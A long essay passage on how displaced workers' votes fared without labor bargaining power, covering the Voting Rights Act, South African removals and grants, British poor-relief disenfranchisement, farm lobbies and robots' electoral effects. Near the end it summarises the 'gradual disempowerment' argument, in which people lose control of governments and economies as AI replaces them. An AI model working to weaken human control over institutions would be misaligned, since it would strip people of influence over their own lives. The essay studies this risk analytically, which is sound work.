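The politicians who sent this money were almost all white. Around 1980, Black members held about 13 percent as many state senate seats in the seven states as they would have held in proportion to the Black population, and about 28 percent as many seats in the lower houses. George Wallace, who had promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, was courting Black voters by the 1970s. A governor can pave a road or fund a school in a Black district without taking anything obvious from white supporters, so it can be worth spending money to win the votes of even a minority that always loses on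 racial questions. Earlier case studies of Tuskegee, Durham and six Florida communities had found better street paving, garbage collection and police and fire services in Black neighborhoods after the Act.

This is the best evidence that a vote has value apart from work, but it applies less clearly to displaced cotton workers than to Black southerners in general. Cascio and Washington weighted counties by population, so their result describes the average person, and counties with large cities count for much more than the small rural counties where machines had replaced the pickers. Without the weights, the effect is smaller and no longer statistically significant. The year-by-year estimates are also noisy, and only the one for 1977 is clearly different from zero. The figures also track money only as far as the county government. In the Delta, county officials were usually white, and they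 decided which schools got the money.

Nothing in this evidence suggests that the vote brought back jobs. State aid could improve schools but couldn't make employers hire their graduates. According to de Jong, unemployment and poverty were rising among people who had stayed.

### Removals and grants in South Africa

White farmers in South Africa long had the same reason as cotton planters to hold on to workers. Black people could own land only in reserves that eventually covered about 13 percent of the country, and pass laws stopped farm workers from leaving for better-paid jobs in the towns. From the 1940s farmers bought large numbers of tractors, and later combine harvesters, so they needed fewer families living on their land all year.

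The government then began to abolish labor tenancy, under which a family worked for the farmer for part of the year in return for a plot. It sent many of the families to the reserves, which it now called homelands. A 1967 government circular said that Black people should go there once they were "no longer fit for work or superfluous in the labour market." The Surplus People Project, a group of researchers and activists who documented the removals, estimated that the state moved about 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1983. More than a million of them came from white-owned farms. Machines were only one cause, since the government also wanted to keep Black people from settling permanently in what it called white areas. But it had tolerated large numbers of them on the farms while farmers needed their labor.

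The displaced people in South Africa had no vote for the national parliament and could not strike. They gained the vote in 1994 largely because of pressure from others, including strikes by miners and factory workers, revolts in the urban townships, and foreign sanctions.

The new electorate included millions of people without jobs. Official unemployment was around 20 percent in the mid-1990s and has been above 30 percent for most of the 2020s, and only about four in ten adults of working age have a job. The number of people receiving social grants rose from around 3 million in the mid-1990s to about 16 million, or nearly a third of the population, by the early 2010s. Most of the increase came from a child support grant that began in 1998 at 100 rand a month for children under seven. Later governments extended it to children under 18. Eligibility depends on the caregiver's income, not on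 whether anybody in the household has ever worked.

Jobless voters probably had more influence by deciding which party governed than by threatening to switch parties. The African National Congress won more than 60 percent of the vote in every national election from 1994 to 2014, so it was in little danger of losing power while the grants were growing. The constitution also gave people a right to social security that they could enforce in court. Some of the credit for the grants belongs to the last white government, which made old-age pensions equal across races in 1993, although the election was only months away.

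Voters without work gained much less on jobs, land and help for working-age adults. In 2002 a government committee recommended a small basic income for everybody, but the cabinet did not adopt it. Unemployed adults without children had no regular grant until the pandemic of 2020, when the state began paying them 350 rand a month. Parliament passed laws in 1996 and 1997 to protect people living on farms. But a 2005 survey for the Nkuzi Development Association, a land rights group, estimated that farmers had evicted about 940,000 Black people in the ten years after 1994, more than in the ten years before.

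### Losing the vote by asking for help

In nineteenth-century Britain, a man who accepted poor relief lost the right to vote, whereas a South African who takes a grant keeps it. The 1832 Act barred any town voter who had received parish relief in the previous twelve months, and Parliament applied the same rule to the men it enfranchised later. A laborer who lost his winter work and received parish relief therefore could not vote in an election within the next year, when he might have wanted to more than ever.

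In 1861 John Stuart Mill, who wanted votes for women and for most working men, defended the rule that people on parish relief could not vote. He called relief a "peremptory disqualification for the franchise," because people who could not support themselves should not be able to help themselves to other people's money. His argument treats the vote as a share in managing a common fund, open only to those who pay in. By this reasoning, workers who went on relief after machines replaced them could justly lose their vote. An obvious objection is that laws bind people on relief as much as anyone else, and a legislature that never needs their votes can make relief as harsh as it likes.

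Parliament relaxed the rule in steps. In 1885 it let people accept free medical care from the parish without losing the vote, and the Old Age Pensions Act of 1908 did the same for people drawing a pension. In 1918 Parliament abolished the rule for parliamentary elections. In the United States, several state constitutions, including those of Massachusetts and Maine, barred "paupers" from voting. Officials often ignored these clauses, but some were still in force in the 1930s, when millions of people who had worked all their lives needed relief.

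The British change came shortly before unemployment passed 2 million in 1921. People on relief could now help elect the boards of guardians, the local bodies that set relief payments, and several boards in mining and dockland districts began to pay more than ministers thought proper. In 1926 a majority in Parliament let the health minister replace elected guardians with appointed ones. He did so in West Ham, Chester-le-Street and Bedwellty, ending the control that jobless voters had won over those boards.

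### English farm laborers after 1884

The Reform Act of 1884 gave the vote to most male heads of household in the English counties, including farm laborers. The laborers were in a weak position in the labor market. Joseph Arch's National Agricultural Labourers' Union had claimed 86,000 members in 1874, but farmers in eastern England locked them out that year and won, and by the early 1880s the union had less than a quarter of that membership. Farmers were also buying reaping machines, and those who could not compete with cheap American wheat turned cropland into pasture, which needs fewer workers.

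The laborers' votes brought quick but modest results. The 1885 law on medical care came just before the first election in which they could vote, and it mainly protected men like them, who often relied on the parish doctor. Arch won a seat in Parliament that year. Both big parties began to promise laborers land. An 1887 act let local authorities buy land to rent out as allotments, an 1892 act did the same for small farms, and an 1894 act created elected parish councils. Farmers and landowners ran most local authorities, so few used their new powers over land at first.

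Wages are a better test of what the vote could do when labor was not scarce. Laborers had no minimum wage for more than thirty years after they got the vote. Parliament gave them one in 1917, when German submarines were sinking food ships and the country badly needed people to grow grain. Parliament abolished it in 1921, when grain prices collapsed, and laborers' pay fell by more than a third within about two years. Until then, laborers had had a minimum wage only while their work was badly needed. But in 1924 the first Labour government, which depended on working-class votes and had hardly any rural seats to defend, set up county wage committees although farm labor was plentiful. Laborers had to wait for allies in the towns who wanted to help them and had the votes in Parliament to do it.

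### The same vote in 1867 and 1965

After the Civil War, Congress put the former Confederate states under military rule, and within a year of the 1867 legislation the army had registered more than 700,000 Black men to vote. Planters desperately needed their labor then, but when Black people in the same counties regained the vote in 1965, that work was disappearing.

*Was Freedom Road a Dead End?* (Frieden, Grossman and Lowery, 2025) compares counties that had more federal troops and offices of the Freedmen's Bureau, the agency that helped former slaves, with counties that had fewer. Where the federal presence was stronger, more Black men registered to vote, local property taxes and school spending rose, and Black families were more likely to own farms and homes even decades later. These gains were smaller where cotton dominated and landowners most needed Black workers, a difference Frieden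 and colleagues attribute to the lasting power of the planters. The comparison suggests but does not prove that the federal presence caused the gains, because the army did not station its troops at random and sent larger garrisons to counties with more Black residents.

Planters' need for Black labor also did not protect Black workers' right to vote after Reconstruction. Once Washington stopped enforcing that right, southern Democrats took it away over about 25 years through violence, fraud and finally new state constitutions. The voting rights won in 1965 have lasted more than twice as long, although planters stopped needing Black workers almost at once. The clearest difference is that Congress repeatedly renewed the Voting Rights Act and courts forced states to redraw their electoral maps.

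Votes therefore worked without the bargaining power of labor only under fairly demanding conditions. The voters had to be numerous enough to choose the government, as in South Africa, or to swing a contest between white candidates, as in much of the South. Their opponents had to be unable to change the rules against them. Where those opponents ran the county or the state, a higher government had to be willing to overrule them, as Washington did in Mississippi. In West Ham, Westminster instead overruled the local officials the voters had elected. Even when these conditions were met, voters won schools, pensions and grants much more readily than land or jobs.

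Federal protection of voting rights depended on courts and majorities that voters in the cotton counties could not control. In *Shelby County v. Holder* in 2013, the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which states needed federal approval, known as preclearance, before changing their election rules. Mississippi has since been able to change its rules without that approval. The Economic Policy Institute counts the decision as part of a renewed backlash against Black political power.

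## Why farm owners kept their influence as farm work shrank

Black farm workers in the Mississippi Delta needed federal courts and an act of Congress to protect what influence they had, but the planters who had replaced them with machines kept theirs without that help. Farm owners across the rich world also kept their influence, even as machines took over most of their own work and farming's share of employment fell to a few percent. Governments went on supporting the remaining farmers, often more generously than before. Mechanization had made many landowners less hostile to democracy, and most of them did well under democratic government.

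### Fewer farms, more support for each

Farming employed 38 percent of American workers in 1900 and 4 percent in 1970, according to the National Academies' *Colleges of Agriculture at the Land Grant Universities* (1995). Between 1950 and 2000 the number of family members working on farms fell by almost three-quarters, while the number of hired workers fell by about half.

The table divides the federal government's direct payments to farmers by the number of farms. The amounts are approximate and in 2026 prices.

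| Year | Farms | Farming's share of the labor force | Direct payments per farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5.4 million | 11 percent | $700 |
| 1970 | 2.9 million | 4 percent | $11,000 |
| 2000 | 2.1 million | About 2 percent | $21,000 |
| 2024 | 1.9 million | Under 2 percent | $6,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.9 million | Under 2 percent | $23,000 |

The table overstates the rise since 1950 because it leaves out crop price supports, which were the main way the government helped farmers in 1950. Farms also got bigger, from an average of 195 acres in 1945 to 441 around 2000, according to Amber Waves (2005), a Department of Agriculture magazine. Payments also swing from year to year. *Higher Federal Payments Won’t Prevent Farm Income Decline* (Good, 2026) reports that they fell to $10.7 billion in 2024 and that the department expects $43.6 billion in 2026. Yet farmers' net income in 2026 is above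 its average for the previous twenty years, and the payments make up about 30 percent of it.

Japan had about 6 million farm households in 1960, when roughly 30 percent of its workers farmed, and 1.7 million in 2020, when about 3 percent did. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, measures farm support as a share of farm receipts, counting both government payments and the higher prices shoppers pay because of import barriers. By this measure, Japan's support fell from more than 60 percent in the late 1980s to 32 percent in 2022–24, which Food Industry Network's *Government support for Canadian farmers has plummeted* compares with 7 percent for the United States. Japan's total support roughly halved, from about 7 trillion yen a year to a little over 3 trillion. But so many farms had closed that support per household rose from about 1.7 million yen to about 2 million, which is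 about the same after inflation.

Rich countries' protection of farming rose from the 1950s to the early 1980s, while farm jobs were disappearing fastest. Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen (2013), in *Political Economy of Public Policies*, document this with data on 82 countries. They compare how much government policy raises returns in farming and in other industries. If policy adds 50 percent to farmers' returns and 20 percent to manufacturers', farmers are 25 percent ahead (150 divided by 120). Many poor countries favor other industries over farming. If policy takes 10 percent from farmers' returns and adds 30 percent to manufacturers', farmers are 31 percent behind (90 divided by 130).

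### A few dollars from everyone else

Supporting farmers gets cheaper as their numbers fall. Suppose a country has 100 households, and each farm household wants $1,000 a year. If 40 households farm, the other 60 must pay about $667 each. If two households farm, the other 98 pay about $20 each, and few of them will protest over $20. Richer households also spend a smaller share of their income on food, so higher food prices bother them less.

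The small number of farm owners explains why support per farm can grow while the total stays modest. Budget support to farming in OECD countries averaged 0.4 percent of national income in 2024, according to the OECD's *Agriculture and primary sectors*. But it doesn't explain why governments chose farm owners, because hired farm workers were also a small group, as were the last handloom weavers, whom Parliament could have helped at little cost.

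Another reason is that small groups can organize to lobby more easily than large ones, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose every $1,000 spent on lobbying brings an industry $100,000, shared equally among its farms. In an industry of 50 farms, a farmer who gives $1,000 gets back $2,000. In an industry of 5 million farms, the same farmer gets back 2 cents and is better off letting others pay. With these numbers, a farmer profits from contributing only when there are fewer than 100 farms.

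Olson's argument fits American sugar well. A few thousand growers, some of them very large, benefit from import limits that cost each shopper a few dollars a year. But it can't explain the influence of farmers as a whole, because 1.9 million farms is still an enormous group. Olson knew this, and argued that farmers joined the biggest farm organization for members-only services such as cheap insurance, and that their dues paid for the lobbying.

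### How the government helped to build the farm lobby

Farm owners had a national organization, the American Farm Bureau Federation, which federal money helped to create. A 1914 law paid for county agents, who taught farmers new methods. The agents encouraged farmers to form local bureaus, partly so that they would have an audience for their teaching, and in 1919 the bureaus formed the national federation. In 1921 senators from both parties met in its Washington office and organized a "farm bloc," which soon won laws regulating meatpackers and grain trading.

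The Department of Agriculture became another lasting channel of influence for farm owners. Since the 1930s it has had its own lending corporation, which can now borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury, so the department can often help farmers without a new law from Congress. In December 2025 it announced $12 billion in one-time payments to farmers hurt by trade disputes (USDA, *Trump Administration Announces $12 Billion Farmer Bridge Payments for American Farmers*, 2025). The following October it announced a record $13.8 billion under its regular price and revenue programs.

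Members of Congress from farm districts fill most of the seats on the agriculture committees. Starting in 1973, they combined farm support and food stamps in one bill, which gave members from cities a reason to vote for it. This bargain may no longer be necessary, since in July 2025 Congress raised crop price guarantees in the same law that cut food stamps.

*Why Do Members of Congress Support Agricultural Protection?* (Bellemare and Carnes, 2015) compares members' votes on farm bills between 1999 and 2009 with the number of farm owners and managers in each member's district, donations from farm groups, and whether the member had worked as a farmer. All three helped explain the votes, but the number of farm owners and managers explained much of the difference between members. The comparison can't measure how much eighty years of organizing had influenced Congress as a whole, since every member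 faced the same Farm Bureau and the same Department of Agriculture.

Federal payments to farmers reached $57.7 billion in 2026 prices in 2020, the highest of the past decade. Two years earlier, RANE's *The Agriculture Industry Is Losing Its Voice in American Politics* (2018) had argued that farmers were losing their sway over Congress as mechanization and mergers reduced their numbers. The relative size of support fits that argument better, since support has fallen as a share of farm receipts in most countries over the past twenty years, though this decline has recently paused. The OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026) puts total support in 56 countries at a record of more than $950 billion in 2025, and finds that it has grown faster than farm output since 2023.

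Britain shows how much the institutions matter. When it was in the European Union, its farmers shared a common farm budget that French and Irish farmers also defended. After Britain left in 2020, England began phasing out payments based on acreage. British support is now 4.4 percentage points below the EU's, according to FarmingUK's *UK farmers receive less support than EU counterparts, OECD finds* (2026).

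### Rural votes that counted for more

Until the 1960s many American states let rural districts keep their seats while people moved to the cities. In Alabama, Lowndes County had one state senator for 15,417 residents, while Jefferson County, which includes Birmingham, had one for 634,864. Most of the people of Lowndes County were Black, and at the start of 1965 none of them had been able to register to vote. They were counted in the population that gave the county its seat, but white residents, including the landowners they worked for, chose the senator.

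The Supreme Court required districts of roughly equal population in rulings from 1962 to 1964. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Alan Gerber and James Snyder estimated that these rulings moved about $7 billion a year in state money from the formerly overrepresented counties to the others. But federal payments to farmers rose by about half between 1965 and 1970, just after rural areas had lost seats in the House of Representatives.

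One reason may be that the rulings did not touch the U.S. Senate, where Wyoming has as many votes as California, which has almost 70 times as many people. Another possible reason is that farm organizations had already won permanent programs, which are easier to keep than to win. In Japan's 1972 election, a vote in the most favored rural district counted almost five times as much as one in the least favored city district. The country's highest court declared this unconstitutional in 1976 but let the election result stand.

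### What the land was worth

A farm subsidy raises the price of land. Suppose an acre earns $100 a year after costs, and buyers want a 5 percent return. They will pay $2,000 for it. If they expect the government to add $20 a year forever, they will pay $2,400. The buyer still earns 5 percent, because the seller received the value of the subsidy in the higher price. But if the government ends the payment, the buyer loses $400 an acre. Even farmers who gained nothing from a subsidy therefore have a strong reason to defend it, and so do the banks that lent them money to buy the land.

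The example probably exaggerates how much landowners gain from subsidies. The economist Barrett Kirwan found that landlords captured only about a quarter of each extra subsidy dollar in higher rents, and tenants kept the rest. Still, ownership made displacement much less painful. A farmer who could not afford to compete with bigger machines could sell the land, at a price that included some of the neighbors' future subsidies, while a hired worker who lost a job to the same machines had no land to sell.

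### The workers Congress left out

In 1922 Congress let farmers join together to market their crops without being prosecuted as a monopoly. In 1935 it gave most private-sector employees the right to form unions and bargain, but left out "any individual employed as an agricultural laborer." The first federal minimum wage, in 1938, also left out farm workers. The sponsors needed the votes of southern members, who wanted cheap labor, as did the farm organizations. Hired workers had no comparable lobby. Congress extended the minimum wage to some farm workers in 1966, but farm workers still have no federal right to bargain or to overtime pay.

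Farm workers benefited in one way from their exclusion from federal labor law, because Congress's 1947 ban on unions pressuring shops that sold an employer's goods did not apply to them. From 1965 to 1970 the union led by Cesar Chavez organized a national boycott of California grapes, and the growers signed contracts. The boycott worked by reducing sales, so it did not depend on the pickers being hard to replace. California gave farm workers bargaining rights in 1975, but the union now has fewer than 10,000 members.

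Public money sometimes paid for the machines that replaced hired workers. The University of California helped develop a tomato harvester, and growers rushed to buy it after the government ended a program in 1964 that had brought in Mexican workers on temporary contracts. A worker on the machine picked 0.35 tons an hour, compared with 0.19 by hand. The economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler calculated that the savings could have covered the displaced workers' lost wages and left a large gain, but no one required growers to compensate them. Cheaper tomatoes did lead to more planting, which created other jobs in fields and canneries. Binswanger and Deininger (1997), in *Explaining Agricultural and Agrarian Policies in Developing Countries*, describe the same pattern in Brazil, Colombia, Guatemala and South Africa, where cheap government credit encouraged large farmers to buy machinery that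 displaced labor.

### Family farms and the food supply

Voters' sympathy for family farms probably makes subsidies easier to defend, but it doesn't explain who gets them. About 97 percent of American farms are family farms. Large family farms, 5 percent of the total, produce about half of the output, according to Salina Post's *Family farms remain backbone of U.S. Agriculture* (2026). Most payments depend on acreage or output, so they go mainly to the larger farms. A policy based on sympathy would have favored small farmers and hired workers, who are generally poorer.

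Fear of hunger is a better explanation, at least in Japan and western Europe, where many people went hungry in the 1940s, but it fits badly with what governments paid for. The United States began its modern farm programs in 1933 by paying farmers to grow less, and it has long subsidized cotton, which is grown mainly for fiber. From 1970 to 2018, Japan paid farmers to stop growing rice in some of their paddies.

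New Zealand provides a test of both explanations. In 1984 its government began abolishing almost all farm subsidies, which had supplied about a third of farm receipts, and it finished within a few years. Officials expected as many as 8,000 farms to fail, but only about 800 did, and the country went on exporting most of its food. New Zealand farmers were organized and popular, but they earned most of the country's export income, so supporting them was expensive for everyone else. Parliament had also ended the extra weight of rural votes in 1945.

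New Zealand's farmers kept their land and livelihoods after they lost their subsidies, so owning land was enough to protect them from what happened to displaced farm workers. Organization and extra representation probably explain why farmers elsewhere also kept public money. Comparing American farm owners with hired workers can't show which of these three advantages mattered most, because the workers had none of them, and many also couldn't vote because they were Black southerners or not citizens.

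Farm owners could also still withhold food, because they went on producing it after machines did most of the work. In early 2024 farmers blocked roads with tractors across Europe, and the European Commission withdrew a plan to halve pesticide use. Some proposals for public ownership of AI firms would give people only shares in automated businesses. Like farm owners, these shareholders would receive income from property, but they could not stop the supply of anything.

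## Robots, job loss and elections since the 1990s

Unlike farm owners, most factory workers in the United States and western Europe had no land, permanent organizations or product to sell when industrial robots arrived, but they could vote. Industrial robots are machines that run without an operator and can do several jobs, such as welding, painting and packing. The number of robots in the two regions rose fourfold between 1993 and 2007. Carmakers used 38 percent of them.

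### How researchers measure exposure to robots

Data on robots are broken down by country and industry, not by town, so researchers estimate an area's exposure from the industries its people worked in before robots spread and the number of robots each industry later added per thousand workers. For example, if car plants employ 10 percent of an area's workers and electronics plants employ 5 percent, and carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers while electronics firms add 4, the area's exposure is 2.2 robots per thousand workers (0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 4). An area where people work mainly in shops and offices has an exposure close to zero.

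Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, used this method to compare 722 American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. American firms might have bought robots because of troubles of their own, such as bad labor relations, so the study calculated exposure from how fast the same industries adopted robots in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 percent, which amounts to about six jobs per robot. The national loss was smaller, at 3.3 jobs per robot, because robots make goods cheaper for people elsewhere. That figure depends on a model of how zones trade with each other. MIT Sloan puts the total at about 400,000 jobs. Robots did much of their damage in a few places, above all Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw, according to MIT News'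 *How many jobs do robots really replace?*

The method gives the wrong answer if something else hit the same areas at the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the exposed zones were not falling behind between 1970 and 1990, and that exposure to robots hardly overlapped with exposure to Chinese imports. The overlap with Mexican imports was much larger, with a correlation of 0.43 in their data, presumably because car production was also moving to Mexico.

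Areas with similar industries also tend to do well or badly together, even when they are far apart, so the 722 zones provide less independent evidence than 722 unrelated places would. In *Shift-Share Designs*, Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018) invented random shocks for each American industry and tested whether they had affected local jobs and pay. Because the shocks were made up, a sound test would find an effect only about 5 percent of the time, but the usual tests found one in up to 55 percent of the trials.

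This problem also matters for research on elections. When Park (2026), in *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, reanalyzed an influential study by Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig on Chinese imports and voting in Europe, the results were no longer statistically significant. Park died before finishing the manuscript, which concerns imports, not robots. But Colantone and Stanig later measured exposure to robots in much the same way, so their findings on robots need the same check.

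### The 2016 election in the United States

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2016 with Mitt Romney's in 2012 in 3,108 counties. Counties at the 75th percentile of robot exposure swung toward Trump by 1.3 percentage points more than those at the 25th. Each extra unit of exposure was associated with a swing of 2.0 points. The estimate fell to 0.5 points when they compared counties within the same state and controlled for education, race, age, industry and Chinese imports. Using an instrumental variable based on each area's industries in 1980, they estimated 1.3 points.

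Frey and colleagues then used the 1.3-point estimate to simulate the 2016 election. In their simulation, if exposure to robots had grown 95 percent less from 2011 to 2015, Hillary Clinton would have carried Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania and won with 278 electoral votes.

That result is fragile. Pennsylvania switches by a hundredth of a percentage point. With the 0.5-point estimate, only Michigan switches, and Trump still wins. A second instrument, based on European robots, was too weak to be useful with all the controls included. Comparing counties shows that the exposed ones moved more than the rest, but it doesn't show how the whole country would have voted without robots.

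Trade with Mexico and the federal bailout of the carmakers could also explain part of the swing in car towns. Frey and colleagues controlled for Chinese imports but not Mexican ones, and Trump campaigned hard against the trade agreement with Mexico. Romney had opposed the bailout, so Republican support in these towns may have been unusually low in 2012. Robots probably helped Trump in the industrial Midwest, but there is little evidence that they decided the election.

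### The radical right in western Europe

In *We Were the Robots* (2019), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied fourteen western European countries from 1993 to 2016. They compared regions voting in the same election and used robot adoption in other countries as an instrumental variable. Where robot exposure in the two years before an election was one standard deviation higher, radical-right parties, whose average vote share was 5.7 percent, won 1.8 percentage points more of the vote. Without the instrument, the difference was about half as large.

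Regional figures can't show who changed their vote, and people's current jobs are a poor guide to how robots affected them. A welder who lost a job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant would look safe from automation. Anelli and colleagues therefore used employment patterns from the early 1990s to predict the job each of nearly 100,000 survey respondents would have had then, given their age, sex, education and region. They combined this with a rating of how easily machines could do that job and the country's pace of robot adoption. A rise of one standard deviation in this personal exposure made someone 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right, or 1.3 points with a different rating of jobs. Bocconi University, where the three worked, reports that the published version found a gap of 3.5 points between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure.

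Among people in the same region and year, this measure of exposure varies only with age, sex and education, so it may partly reflect other reasons why less educated men vote for the radical right. When Anelli and colleagues controlled for social class, basic values and views on gay rights, the 2.8-point estimate fell by about a quarter. The published study, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), finds that the link also remains after controlling for nativism and fear of losing status. Exposure to robots probably does increase support for the radical right, but one or two points is a safer estimate than three.

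Many of the voters who moved right still had their jobs. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes research by Thomas Kurer on workers in routine jobs in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Those who kept such jobs were more likely to vote for the populist right, while those who lost or left them leaned toward left-wing parties but were 6 to 15 percent more likely to abstain. A summary by IFOW, a British research institute, also links fear of decline to radical-right voting and actual hardship to apathy. If this is right, workers displaced by machines lost some of their electoral weight because fewer of them voted.

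People who gained from technology also changed their votes. Aina Gallego and colleagues found that educated British workers in industries that used more computers became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour. Far more people work with computers than have lost jobs to robots, so even a small shift among the winners could have more effect on who governs. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots destroyed factory jobs but new service jobs made up for the loss. The main losers were young people, who found fewer factory jobs open to them.

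### Why workers at risk did not turn to the left

Workers in jobs that machines could do tend to want the government to reduce inequality, according to two studies that Anelli and colleagues cite. Yet exposure to robots reduced the mainstream left's vote. Parties that combined free-market economics with trade protection gained votes, while support for left-wing parties that opposed free trade did not clearly change. Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job*, an account of the research by Anelli and colleagues, reports that exposure also increased support for the radical left, but only a third as much as for the right.

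The left's policies were part of the reason. By the 1990s, many social democratic parties had moved toward the center on economics, and weaker unions gave them fewer ties to factory workers. In 2017 the French Socialist candidate, Benoît Hamon, did propose a basic income and a tax on robots, and won 6 percent of the vote. He was running after an unpopular Socialist president, so the result is weak evidence of how voters saw the proposals.

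Distrust is another explanation. Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. A benefit has to last for years to replace a career, so voters who expect the next government to cut it, as the poor do in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, have little reason to choose a party for promising it. Distrust explains abstention and votes against established parties well, but not why the right gained more than the left.

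Workers who lose their jobs to machines may blame trade and immigration instead. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik found that people tended to favor import protection even when technology had caused the job losses. In another experiment, people asked to choose whom to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. But many workers know that machines eliminate jobs. In a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work, 35 percent gave technology as a reason and 32 percent gave jobs going overseas. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments that convinced American workers that automation threatened jobs, but their views on trade, immigration and welfare did not change. Blame on foreigners therefore seems to come from more than a lack of information.

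Loss of status fits Kurer's results best, because people who still have a job and a wage have standing left to lose. A party that promises to restore an older way of life offers them something that a benefit does not. Jacobs (2026) puts this idea into a simple model in *What is Work For?*. If a job pays 100 a day, and its companionship, purpose and standing are worth another 15 to the worker, a benefit that replaced the whole wage would still leave the worker 15 a day worse off.

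Jacobs, who works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and India in mid-2026. Google DeepMind supported the study. Only 26 percent of the workers Jacobs could classify cared mainly about pay and benefits. One in five said they would keep their job even if they were offered 120 percent of their salary to leave, and this share varied little with income.

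Most people would leave their jobs for less than full pay, though. The typical worker who cared mainly about money would leave for a guaranteed 70 percent of salary, and the typical worker motivated by the work itself for 80 percent. Those who cared most about status would accept 60 percent, which counts against the idea that money can't make up for lost standing. However, Jacobs thinks they would use the money to look for a more prestigious role, and a dismissed worker may feel differently from one who chooses to go. American unemployment benefits usually replace half of a worker's pay or less, and most states end them after 26 weeks or sooner. Voters' lack of interest in these benefits may be due as much to their modest size as to the meaning of work.

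In the survey, workers who cared mainly about pay were the furthest left on redistribution and also the most eager to tear down existing political institutions. Workers with other motives became more likely to call the system "rigged" when they expected AI to harm jobs in their industry. These opinions about a threat may not predict how people vote after losing a job.

### What the changed votes brought

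Industrial workers in the Midwest had electoral weight. Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin voted for the winner in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and both parties competed for these states. Trump put tariffs on steel, aluminum and Chinese goods in 2018. Joe Biden kept most of the tariffs on Chinese goods, and in 2023 became the first sitting president to join a picket line, outside a General Motors site in Michigan.

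Displaced workers got much less than this attention suggests. The table lists some of the main measures that could have helped them and one that may hurt them.

| Measure | Who could benefit | What it did for workers displaced by robots |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, United States, until 2022 | People who lost jobs to imports or to moves abroad | Paid for retraining only if trade had also cost them the job |
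| Tariffs, United States, from 2018 | Firms competing with imports | No measurable gain in jobs |
| Early retirement, Italy, 2019–2021 | People aged 62 or over with 38 years of contributions | Helped older workers with long careers |
| Citizens' income, Italy, 2019–2023 | Poor households | Paid them if they were poor enough |
| Medicaid work rule, United States, 2025 law | Nobody directly | Requires many low-income adults to prove 80 hours a month of work, training or volunteering by 2027 |

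The economists David Autor, Anne Beck, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the 2018 tariffs did not raise employment in the industries they protected. Retaliation by other countries reduced employment, mainly in farming, and the government paid farmers billions of dollars in compensation. Even so, people in areas with protected industries became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. Trump imposed much broader tariffs in 2025, and manufacturing employment fell that year. Tariffs could not have done much for workers displaced by robots, because a company that moves production back from abroad can install robots in its new factory.

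Congress never opened Trade Adjustment Assistance to people who had lost their jobs to machines alone. The economist Benjamin Hyman found that workers who got the program's retraining earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers whose applications had failed. In 2022 Congress let the program lapse for new applicants.

Italy comes closer to a case where displaced workers' votes brought them money. In 2018 the Five Star Movement, which had promised a guaranteed minimum income, formed a government with the radical-right League. The coalition introduced that benefit, known as the citizens' income, and an early retirement scheme. More than a million households received the citizens' income, but most of them were in the south, while most of Italy's robots were in northern factories. Giorgia Meloni's right-wing government then abolished it. Since 2024, working-age adults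 with no children, disabled relatives or elderly people at home have been able to claim only a temporary payment, initially 350 euros a month, while they take part in training or similar programs.

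## Which sources of influence AI would weaken

Most factory workers who lost their jobs to robots could still look for work elsewhere, because robots did only certain tasks in certain industries. AI could do far more kinds of work, in offices, laboratories and armies as well as factories. If it did, people could lose several sources of influence at once.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

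*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their governments and economies even if no AI system tried to seize it.

1. Governments, companies and other large institutions serve people's interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them just by being needed, since an economy needs workers and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
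3. AI can increasingly replace people in these roles. Competition pushes companies and states to let it, because those that hold back fall behind.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and strikes and votes also lose force.
5. The losses reinforce each other. For example, a company that earns more by replacing workers can spend more on lobbying against limits on AI.
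6. People could end up unable to influence what happens to them, or even to secure food and shelter.

Kulveit and colleagues think an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, could make things worse. People would depend on the government more than ever, and it would no longer need their taxes.

The argument relies heavily on the claim that being needed protects people, which the history of mechanization only partly supports. Employers gave printers and dockworkers good terms because they needed their labor, but southern planters also needed the labor of Black workers and still kept them from voting.

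Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, make a narrower argument that doesn't require workers to become unnecessary. They argue that if AI makes incomes more unequal, inequality weakens democracy, and a weaker democracy does less to limit inequality. Their summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), lists growing elite influence, corruption, populism and public discontent as the links in this cycle. It adds that the cycle could speed up sharply after a shock such as mass layoffs.

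In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracy spread and lasted, von Knebel (2026) worries mainly that democracy could lose its advantages over dictatorship. Rulers shared power partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Democracies then did well because they grew faster, won more wars and corrected their mistakes sooner. AI could reduce these advantages, for instance by letting a dictatorship process enough information to run an economy from the center, which Soviet planners could never do. This forecast is built on other people's studies, some of which conflict, and researchers disagree about whether democracies are more innovative.

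### How far AI has reduced the demand for labor

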